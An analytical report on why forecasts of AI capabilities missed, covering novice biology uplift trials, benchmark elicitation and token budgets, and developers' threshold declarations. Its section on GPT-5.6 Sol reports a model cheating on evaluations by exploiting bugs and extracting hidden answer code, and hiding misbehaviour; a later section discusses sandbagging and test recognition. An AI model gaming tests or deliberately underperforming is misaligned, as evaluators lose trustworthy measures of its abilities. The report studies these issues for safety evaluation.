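They used Fisher's exact test, which assumes that models have no effect and the successes fall into the two groups by chance. If 12 people with models had succeeded, there would have been 17 successes in all, and chance alone would put five or fewer of them in the internet group about 6.4% of the time. With 13 successes in the model group, the probability is 4.1%, below the 5% limit. The trial therefore needed at least 13 successes with models for a statistically significant result, a rate of 16.9%, or more than two and a half times the rate without them.

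Even if models raised the true success rate to 16.9%, the group using them would have fallen short of 13 successes almost half the time by chance. The next table, which allows for chance in both groups, gives the approximate probability of a significant result for several true success rates with models, assuming a true rate of 6.6% without them.

| True success rate with models | Ratio to the internet group | Chance of a significant result |
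|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.8 | 25% |
| 17% | 2.6 | 60% |
| 21% | 3.2 | 80% |
| 27% (the panel's median forecast) | 4.1 | 95% |

Hong and colleagues give higher chances for the first two rows, 36% and 73%, perhaps because they used a less strict approximation. By either calculation, the trial would probably have detected a tripling of the success rate but missed a doubling.

This also affects how harshly to judge the forecasts. The usual 95% interval for the true rate in the internet group runs from 2.8% to 14.5%. The panel's forecast of 12% for unaided beginners is within that range, so it may have been accurate. The interval for the model group runs from 2.0% to 12.6%. The median forecasts of the whole panel, the superforecasters and the virologists all fall outside it, so chance is unlikely to explain all of that error.

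Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, which includes every forecast ratio in the table. Their interval for the difference, from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, excludes all the forecast differences. Both can be true because doubling a 6.6% rate adds fewer than 7 points. The trial is good evidence that the forecasters were wrong about how many beginners would succeed, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to expect a doubling.

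### A computer-based study with a very different result

In the same month that Hong and colleagues published their trial, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that LLMs greatly helped beginners working at a computer ("in silico"). Participants worked on questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Those with LLMs did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

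The study's main result is that beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This appears to be an odds ratio, since adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. The score without models is low partly because SecureBio had removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Measured uplift will look larger on such a test than on one that keeps those questions.

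The exception was a long virology problem, on which the model group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. The researchers gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, and suspect this removed the part of the work where models would have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, describes them as the most rigorous attempts so far to assess this risk empirically. The laboratory trial has the stronger design. In the computer study, only ten people answered the written questions, alternating in a fixed order between working with and without models. Another 47 did the programming problems, usually one each. Because the ten people each answered many questions, their results can show that models helped them, but they are a small sample of beginners.

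Still, a difference between 5% and 17% is too large to dismiss. Better models can't explain why the computer study found so much more uplift, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards aren't a likely explanation either, since they were turned off in the laboratory trial, and about 90% of the computer study's participants who had access to models reported no difficulty getting past them.

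### Why forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high here

A forecaster can make both errors at once, underestimating what models know and overestimating how much of that knowledge a beginner can turn into finished work. In the computer study, beginners failed to draw out some of the models' ability in conversation. On LAB-Bench, the best model working alone scored 60.5%, while beginners using models scored 42.2%. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong later, when the beginner works in a laboratory.

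One explanation is that laboratory skill is mostly tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and doing. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But the results for the separate tasks fit this explanation badly. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful technique and judging the cells by eye. They didn't help people finish assembling DNA, which involves much more work on paper, including choosing the right materials from a list.

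That pattern suggests that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' transcripts for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. A beginner who doesn't recognise such a mistake may lose a week, although a benchmark would record it as one wrong answer.

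Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment. However, people who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't rule out poor use, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. If poor use is the main problem, the trial understates what a practised user could do. Righetti takes this possibility seriously.

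Some of the error may be common to forecasts about any treatment, not just AI. Hong and colleagues cite research covering 100 social science projects, in which forecasters on average overestimated treatment effects. People tend to imagine a treatment working, and may not imagine participants dropping out or running out of time. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures.

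The forecasters may also have been correcting for the earlier mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them after publishing the virology result, so those who knew about it had a reason to expect more from AI in biology generally. This is speculation, since the institute hasn't reported whether forecasters reasoned this way.

Bad advice is the best supported of these explanations, because two separate analyses found it and it fits the results for the DNA task. If wrong answers are the main obstacle, beginners' success rates should rise as models become more accurate, whereas better chatbots will make little difference if the main obstacle is physical skill. The rise could be quite sudden once advice is reliable enough to get someone through every step.

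### Forecasts for the next trial

About three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again, this time about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with the same number of participants but newer models. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026, with the middle half between 6% and 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, with the middle half between 8% and 15%.

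These forecasts are very close to the 2025 result, and some later evidence suggests they may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those used in the trial. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published in May 2026, reports that the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, up from 43.8% for o3 a year earlier. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told the newspaper that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. None of this shows that more beginners would finish the work, and the 2025 trial suggests that high test scores may do little to guarantee it.

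Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results. A trial of the same size will test the forecasts only roughly. With 77 people in the model group, a result between 6% and 7.5% would require exactly five successes, which has less than a one-in-five chance of happening even if the true rate is 7%. Distinguishing the 11% forecast for 2030 from the 6.6% baseline with any confidence would take about 500 people in each group. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR.

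Forecasters could learn more from a trial of the original size by also predicting the results of its intermediate steps. Active Site points out that differences are easier to detect where about half of the participants succeed, as they did at growing cells. On the main measure, only a fairly large surprise would be strong evidence against a forecast. If the true rate with models were 7%, ten or more successes among 77 people would occur only about 4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence that the forecasters had predicted too low a rate.

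## Finding out why a score forecast missed

A missed benchmark forecast is easier to investigate than a missed forecast of a laboratory trial, which is slow and expensive to repeat. Someone can usually run the same model again with a different scaffold, a larger budget or corrected questions. If scores rose because developers found a better way to test their models, a forecaster who attributes the rise to faster progress will probably overestimate the following year's scores.

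A miss has four possible causes:

- The trend was wrong. Models improved faster or more slowly than the forecaster expected.
- Elicitation differed. Testers put more or less effort into getting good performance than the forecaster assumed.
- The test measured something else. Models may have gained points by finding leaked answers, for instance, or lost them on faulty questions.
- The reported result was selective. The published score wasn't typical of the scores that testers got, or the best model never took the test.

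### Splitting a miss into parts

These causes can act together, so it helps to put a number on each. Call the forecast *F* and the published result *R*. Three more scores for the best eligible model connect them:

- *A* is its score on a sound version of the test, with the elicitation the forecaster assumed.
- *B* is its score on the same sound version, with the elicitation testers really used.
- *C* is its average score on the test as it was, flaws included.

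The miss is then

R − F = (A − F) + (B − A) + (C − B) + (R − C)

The four brackets are the errors from trend, elicitation, measurement and reporting. Here is an invented example:

| Score | Value | Part of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast (F) | 60% | |
| Forecaster's setup, sound test (A) | 66% | Trend, 6 points |
| Developer's setup, sound test (B) | 76% | Elicitation, 10 points |
| Developer's setup, including answers the model found online (C) | 79% | Measurement, 3 points |
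| Published score, the best of several runs (R) | 82% | Reporting, 3 points |

The forecast was 22 points too low, but only 6 of those points came from the trend. Errors from different sources can also offset each other, so an accurate forecast may contain two large errors.

Forecasters can usually find only one of the three middle scores and have to estimate the other two. The split is also imperfect, because newer models tend to gain more from better elicitation than older ones, so part of the elicitation gap is due to the trend.

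Before doing any of this, a forecaster should check whether chance could have produced the miss. If a model scores *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error from running it once is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 82% on Cybench's 40 tasks, this is 6 points, so about 95% of runs would land within 12 points of the model's average. The fitted curve's 16-point miss on Cybench is larger than that, but many misses are smaller. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average score on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions ranged from 74% to 80% when the prompt and settings were varied, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that some of OpenAI's own tests had confidence intervals several points wide, and that hacking tests were especially noisy.

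### When the trend was wrong

Isolating the trend requires giving old and new models the same test under the same conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind, run at AISI on three generations of models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and adds earlier results on 71 hacking tasks. Newer models reliably solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis. Better test software can't explain the improvement, since every generation used much the same software.

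Anthropic's models improved more on a fixed set of Cybench tasks in six months than the forecast curve had projected for a year, which suggests that part of the Cybench miss was also a trend error. But forecasters didn't underestimate progress in general, since their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The extra progress on Cybench was probably specific to hacking, or to the way people tested it.

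A trend can also break because models start to work in a new way, as they did when the first reasoning models arrived. The AI judges in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) badly underestimated the mathematical ability of those models, though they did well on ordinary models from the same period. In the study's later tests, the method's errors didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the older ones used for comparison. The underestimates in early 2025 therefore more likely came from a change in how solutions related to ability than from the size of the improvement.

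That case involves only eight models and one subject. The judges also failed to beat a simple baseline in three other periods, including mathematics in early 2024, before there were any reasoning models. A new kind of model is a good explanation for a miss only when the error begins with that model's release and is largest in the subjects where it improved most.

### How much elicitation can move a score

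The best evidence of an elicitation error is a large difference between two tests of the same model. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold for the same model got 62.2%. When they tried their forecasting methods on past models, the two best methods had typical errors of 8 and 10 points. The 29-point gap between scaffolds is about three times as large. In log-odds, the gap is 1.21, which is larger than the 0.95 rise in the best public score over roughly the next year.

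The comparison is slightly unfair because the typical errors came from exam-style tests, where the scaffold matters less. Some of the 29 points may also carry over poorly to other tasks, because the best scaffolds are often tailored to the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing test cases.

On Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for low and high elicitation were only 11 points apart. They thought the gap was small because few people had yet put much work into getting good Cybench scores. If so, their high-elicitation forecast assumed that testers would keep putting in little effort, and some of the 16-point miss came from testers trying harder. Running Claude Opus 4.5, which set the year's top score, with the study's simple scaffold would help show how much of the miss came from elicitation. A score near the low-elicitation forecast of 55%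 would suggest that the forecast trend was about right and that elicitation caused most of the miss, while a score near 75% would mean the trend was wrong.

Scaffolds may matter less for newer models. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available model, and that weaker models were more sensitive. Inference compute, however, has become more important. McFadyen and colleagues raised the number of tokens that models could use and measured the average gain:

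| Benchmark | Usual maximum budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks using a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
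| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the programming tests rose little, partly because the usual budgets for those tests were already large. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and gains on them varied widely between models.

These gains also depend on generous rules. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and one correct answer was enough. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, which raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5. A hacker gets similar feedback, because it is usually clear whether an attack worked, but a novice with a biology question may be unable to tell which of several answers to trust.

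### Elicitation on hazard tests

The most dramatic example on a hazard test is an old one, described in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A forecast extrapolated from the original 5% would have been too low because the first scaffold was weak.

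More recent evidence comes from AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so many attackers could afford such runs. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, which could cross a capability threshold.

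Success rates on these tasks rise by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubles. A forecaster can use this to adjust a score from one budget to another:

s(T) ≈ s(T₀) + k × log₂(T / T₀)

Here *s*(*T₀*) is the score at the original budget and *k* is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, *k* is about 5.4 points, so the model would score about 17% with 10 million tokens. The formula is most reliable between budgets that someone has tested. It must fail at large enough budgets, because it has no maximum and a score can't exceed 100%.

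A larger token budget can also change the slope of a trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. At AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that difference equals 13 months of progress. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a trend that doubles every 4.7 months became 60% steeper, it would double every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. A forecast fitted to low-budget results will therefore miss high-budget results by more each year.

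Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit stops models on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a task a person could do in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds the length of AISI's longest task for measuring time horizons, which takes 12 hours.

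None of this shows how much elicitation affects scores on biology tests. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little otherwise. The flat result on HealthBench fits that explanation, though HealthBench is a medical test, not a test of hazardous abilities. OpenAI's researchers noted that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and that gathering good training material for biology requires experts. Biology scores might therefore be too low for reasons that a larger token budget wouldn't fix.

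### When evaluators disagree about the same model

OpenAI's o3 has at least three reported scores on FrontierMath. OpenAI reported about 24%, which the AI 2025 survey used as its starting score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch AI's first result, in April 2025, was about 10%. Epoch AI later gave 18.7% as its highest result. Epoch AI's two results differ by about 9 percentage points, more than the roughly 5 points between its highest result and OpenAI's.

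According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch AI said the original gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more inference compute, or a different set of questions (180 problems instead of 290). The public version of o3 was also a different model, tuned for chat, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version. OpenAI had published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's result, so the gap isn't good evidence of dishonesty. Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by taking the first and last scores from the same evaluator.

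Contamination is harder to rule out. A test is contaminated if a model has seen the questions or answers in training, which can raise its score without making it more capable. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has most of the solutions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch AI planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and a much lower score on those than on the others would be a warning sign of contamination. But a score of 40% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the comparison would reveal only a large difference. Models with web access can also find a benchmark's answers during the test.

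Faulty questions, by contrast, lower scores if they reject correct answers. Early in 2026, Epoch AI doubted that such faults explained why SWE-bench Verified scores had ended 2025 near 81%, below the median forecast of 88%, because other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. But if 20% of the problems were actually impossible, no model could have reached 88%, and forecasters would have little to learn from the miss. Other questions are too easy to get right. On FrontierMath, a model can sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument without solving the problem properly.

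The computers used to run a test can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the most and least generous computing setups. The AI company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another test depending on which software interface connected its model to the test. OpenAI ran o3 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties, and the missing 23 could move a score by up to 4.6 points. On tests like these, a 5-point forecast miss may be due entirely to how the test was run.

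Saturation hides forecast errors rather than causing them. Going from 98% to 99% is as large a step in log-odds as going from 50% to 67%, so a forecast that misses by one percentage point can still be far off about the model's ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites research that found signs of saturation on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation also makes time horizons harder to estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded so often on AISI's longest hacking tasks that AISI had to give their time horizons very wide upper error bars.

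### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

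| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon at a 50% success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Depending on which of these figures it is compared with, that forecast looks too high by a factor of two, too low by a factor of three, or too low by a factor of more than eleven. The figures range from 11.3 to 270 hours, which is more than four and a half doublings, or almost two years of progress at the pace her forecast implied.

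None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes it could have. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed. Forecasts about hacking have a further complication, because breaking into a test environment takes some of the skill that evaluators want to measure.

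METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to judge the model's risk, but a forecaster can't use METR's conclusion to test whether the trend held, because the trend was part of the evidence for it.

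### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is taking a test, because the task looks artificial or resembles one it has seen before. It might then behave more cautiously than usual, look for ways to please the scorer, or fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model trained to avoid dangerous behaviour could do badly on a hacking task because it has worked out what the task is for. Evaluators would then record a low score, and a forecast that was right about the model's ability would look too high.

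The evidence that models recognise tests is fairly strong. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It calls for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

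The evidence that sandbagging has distorted published scores is much weaker. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model cheating, which raises scores, and hiding misbehaviour, but it describes no case of the model deliberately failing a dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart discussed sandbagging in 2024 as something a model might do. Forecasters shouldn't explain a low score by sandbagging without direct evidence, especially since odd failures are common. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, even though their overall scores rose.

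Evaluators can look for such evidence by reading a model's reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this can help distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's capabilities. It works only if the reasoning is honest. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against a model's reasoning, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

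Evaluators can also train a model on the kind of task it failed. If a small amount of training raises the score a lot, the model may already have had the ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this method needs examples of successful work, so it can't reveal an ability that humans don't have. Outside evaluators may also worry that someone has adjusted a model to fail their particular tasks, which METR (2024) gave as a reason for testing models with enhancements.

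### What developers chose to publish

Some respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected developers to withhold alarming hacking scores. Instead, Anthropic published the Cybench score that settled the survey question and later a perfect score on most of the benchmark's tasks, and OpenAI announced Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Epoch AI thinks respondents may also have overestimated OpenAI's incentive to understate biological risk, though it considers this a small part of their error on the biological risk question.

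Withholding scores would have lowered the published result on Cybench, so it can't explain why the result was higher than the forecast. The forecasters were wrong to expect secrecy. Nobody knows how many points this expectation lowered their forecasts by, since only a few dozen people explained their reasoning. Developers published alarming scores in these cases, but they may have withheld others, and outsiders have no list of those.

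A developer might also raise a score by running a test several times and reporting the best result. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outside evaluators lasting access to a model would help, because the evaluators could repeat the developer's tests. If independent runs with the same scaffold, budget and questions consistently score below the published result, selective reporting becomes a plausible explanation. If the conditions differ, the gap is no better evidence of selective reporting than it was in the o3 case.

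Sometimes the selection is unintentional, as with the newer models that nobody had tested on RE-Bench. Outside evaluators also run out of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with little time to repeat a surprising result may miss a dangerous ability or overstate one.

Formally independent evaluators can also be limited in what they publish. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

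### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Old and new models take the same test in the same way, and the improvement still differs from the forecast | Trend |
| Forecasts for many unrelated tests miss in the same direction | Trend |
| The same model scores much higher with another scaffold, or its score is still rising when the tokens run out | Elicitation |
| Two evaluators get different scores for what seems to be the same model | Elicitation, different questions or a different version of the model |
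| The score falls sharply on new questions, or depends on how testers count cheating | Measurement |
| The best models all stop at about the same score, below 100% | Faulty questions, or a few very hard ones |
| A model fails tasks that it can do after a little extra training | Weak elicitation, or possibly sandbagging |
| Independent runs under the same conditions fall below the published score, or the strongest models have no published score | Selective reporting or missing tests |

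## Predicting when a developer will declare a threshold crossed

Researchers can't rerun a company's decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold to find out why a forecast missed, as they can with a benchmark. The company decides once, using evidence that outsiders mostly see afterwards, and it may act before that evidence is conclusive. Developers often give some public notice, which ranged from 25 days to almost a year in the cases below, though the longest notice was also the vaguest.

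### Warnings and what followed them

| Threshold | Warning | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | 25 February 2025: models are "on the cusp" and should cross "in the near future" | 17 July 2025: precautionary designation of ChatGPT agent | 142 days |
| The same | 18 June 2025: upcoming models should reach High | The same | 29 days |
| Anthropic ASL-3 protections against CBRN misuse | February 2025: near-future models might need them | May 2025: precautionary activation for Claude Opus 4 | About 3 months |
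| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | 25 February 2025: OpenAI is preparing safeguards for High | February 2026: precautionary designation of GPT-5.3-Codex | Almost a year |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | 7 August 2026: OpenAI can't rule out Critical for Astra | 1 September 2026: OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the definition | 25 days |

The last row is the only case in which the company found that a model had reached the threshold. The other decisions were precautionary, so a forecaster has to decide first whether "treated as High" counts as High. Anthropic's version of this distinction confused a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how a model that reached ASL-3 differed from one treated as if it had.

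In October 2025, the only Metaculus forecaster on OpenAI's biology levels still expected the first High rating in April 2026, although OpenAI had been treating ChatGPT agent as High since July. The same ambiguity may explain the forecast, which makes sense if a precautionary designation doesn't count, but the forecaster may simply have missed the news.

All four announcements came with a product launch or shortly before one. This follows from the companies' own rules, which require safeguards to be in place before release, so a developer has to decide by then which safeguards a model needs. Anyone who expects a company to declare a threshold crossed for its next major model should therefore spend much of their effort predicting that model's release date.

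### OpenAI's two warnings about biology

The February 2025 warning appeared in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, and this one was for a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests indicated that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI hadn't yet released as a standalone model, so the company had seen more of its next generation of models than readers had.

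The results behind the warning were mixed. A version of the tool with web access but without the extra safety training scored 62% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, compared with an average of 40% for people. OpenAI also considered its long-form questions about biological threats nearly saturated. But the best score on questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols was 28%, below the median expert's 42%.

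On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold, though o3 remained below it. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI didn't give an exact date. It released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3, 29 days after the post.

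The test scores had hardly changed by then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new model did no better than its predecessors on the virology questions. It had the highest score on the laboratory protocols but was still below the median expert. SecureBio's testers put it at roughly o3's level, except on tasks where searching many sources helps. It correctly answered four of ten such questions from a very hard biology test, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI also had seven biosecurity experts each spend three to five hours with the model. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 but noticed wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

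OpenAI explained that its earlier models had already been close to High and that several small improvements could together move a model over the threshold. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI declared the threshold crossed in July in particular. When OpenAI released o3 in April, it published a score of 43% on the protocol questions, just above the median expert, and classified the model as below High. By July it had done more to remove contaminated results, and no model reached 42%, but it still treated ChatGPT agent as High.

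A forecaster extrapolating these scores would have had little reason to expect a designation that month, while someone who took OpenAI's warnings at face value would have expected one soon. But "in the near future" has no deadline, so the February warning was correct if it meant within six months but not if it meant within three.

### Anthropic decided before it had the results

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed only the baseline safeguards because it was far enough below the relevant threshold, which was then called CBRN-3 and worded much like today's CB-1. However, the model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold and planned for that.

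After that launch, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly even if it hadn't yet determined that this was necessary. It said it wanted the protections ready before it might need them, and wanted to start early because it expected to refine them several times.

Once the decision was made, an employee who knew about it could have predicted the activation with near certainty without knowing any biology. Outsiders had much less information. When Anthropic announced the new safeguards, it said it had previously acknowledged a "very real possibility" that near-future models would need them, but that phrase could mean almost any probability.

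The test results still mattered. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly, and Anthropic concluded that it did not approach the threshold. If the company had been set on making a declaration that spring regardless of the evidence, it could have included both models.

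Anthropic's policy also made a precautionary activation likely. The company had to use the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic observed that this determination takes longer as models get closer to the threshold, so a model near it with a launch date approaching will tend to get the stronger protections by default.

The decision was provisional, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that the protections had proved feasible and that it had been improving them since.

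Outsiders had another clue before the launch, when Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which researchers tried to defeat its new ASL-3 filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model didn't require the filters, so Anthropic probably expected to need them later. OpenAI similarly put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3, which it still considered below High. Such preparations are arguably a better guide to the date of a declaration than small changes in test scores, because they also make it easier for the company to err on the side of caution.

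### From Medium to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's February 2025 system card reported the company's first Medium rating in cybersecurity. The released version of the tool solved 47% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises when given 12 attempts per task and no web access, which was enough for Medium but not for High. OpenAI promised harder tests, including a realistic simulated network, and wrote that it must continue preparing safeguards for High. It didn't predict when a model would reach High, so the lead time of almost a year in the table reflects early preparation more than foresight.

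By July 2025, tests still showed little sign of a crossing. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on the hacking exercises. No model OpenAI tested could get through a simulated retailer's network, even with hints, though some succeeded when testers supplied part of the solution code. OpenAI had also replaced its old exercises with a set on which models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower. It reran o3 and o4-mini for comparison, but outsiders could no longer extend the February results into a trend.

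About seven months later, OpenAI treated a model as High. The flat result in July was therefore poor evidence that the threshold was far away. It covered one new model, built mainly to browse and use a computer, and was little help in predicting what OpenAI was training next.

The step to Critical was faster. OpenAI still rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity in their system card because two of them could find software flaws and pieces of working attacks, but they couldn't carry out the whole process on their own. METR was testing one of these models in June 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

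OpenAI already had Astra's first results when it issued that warning, so the 25 days measure how long it took to confirm a preliminary finding. During that time it gathered more evidence. For example, in an exercise built from recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra found two previously unreported flaws and used them in its attack. OpenAI declared the model Critical on 1 September and announced in the same post that the safeguards were now good enough for release, so the date may partly reflect when the safeguards were ready.

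The time a developer takes to reach one level is an unreliable guide to when it will reach the next. OpenAI took about 11 months to go from its first Medium rating in cybersecurity to its first High, and about seven to go from High to Critical. Using the first interval to predict the second would have put Critical in January 2027, four months later than it happened. OpenAI also rewrote its definitions between the Medium and High ratings, so the two intervals aren't directly comparable.

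The cybersecurity pace didn't carry over to biology either. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025. Adding the same seven months would have predicted a Critical designation in February 2026, but OpenAI still classified the GPT-5.6 models, released months after that, as High.

### Thresholds that developers have not declared crossed

Developers publish negative findings as well as threshold crossings. A forecaster needs both to estimate how often a new model moves up a level, because a list of crossings alone would make every threshold look close to being crossed.

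| Threshold | Model | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ASL-4 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The model did not require these still stricter protections |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Results were similar to o3's and below High |
| OpenAI Critical, biological | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Outside experts rated none of their test sessions as Critical |
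| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | GPT-5.6, 2026 | The models could not complete attacks autonomously |
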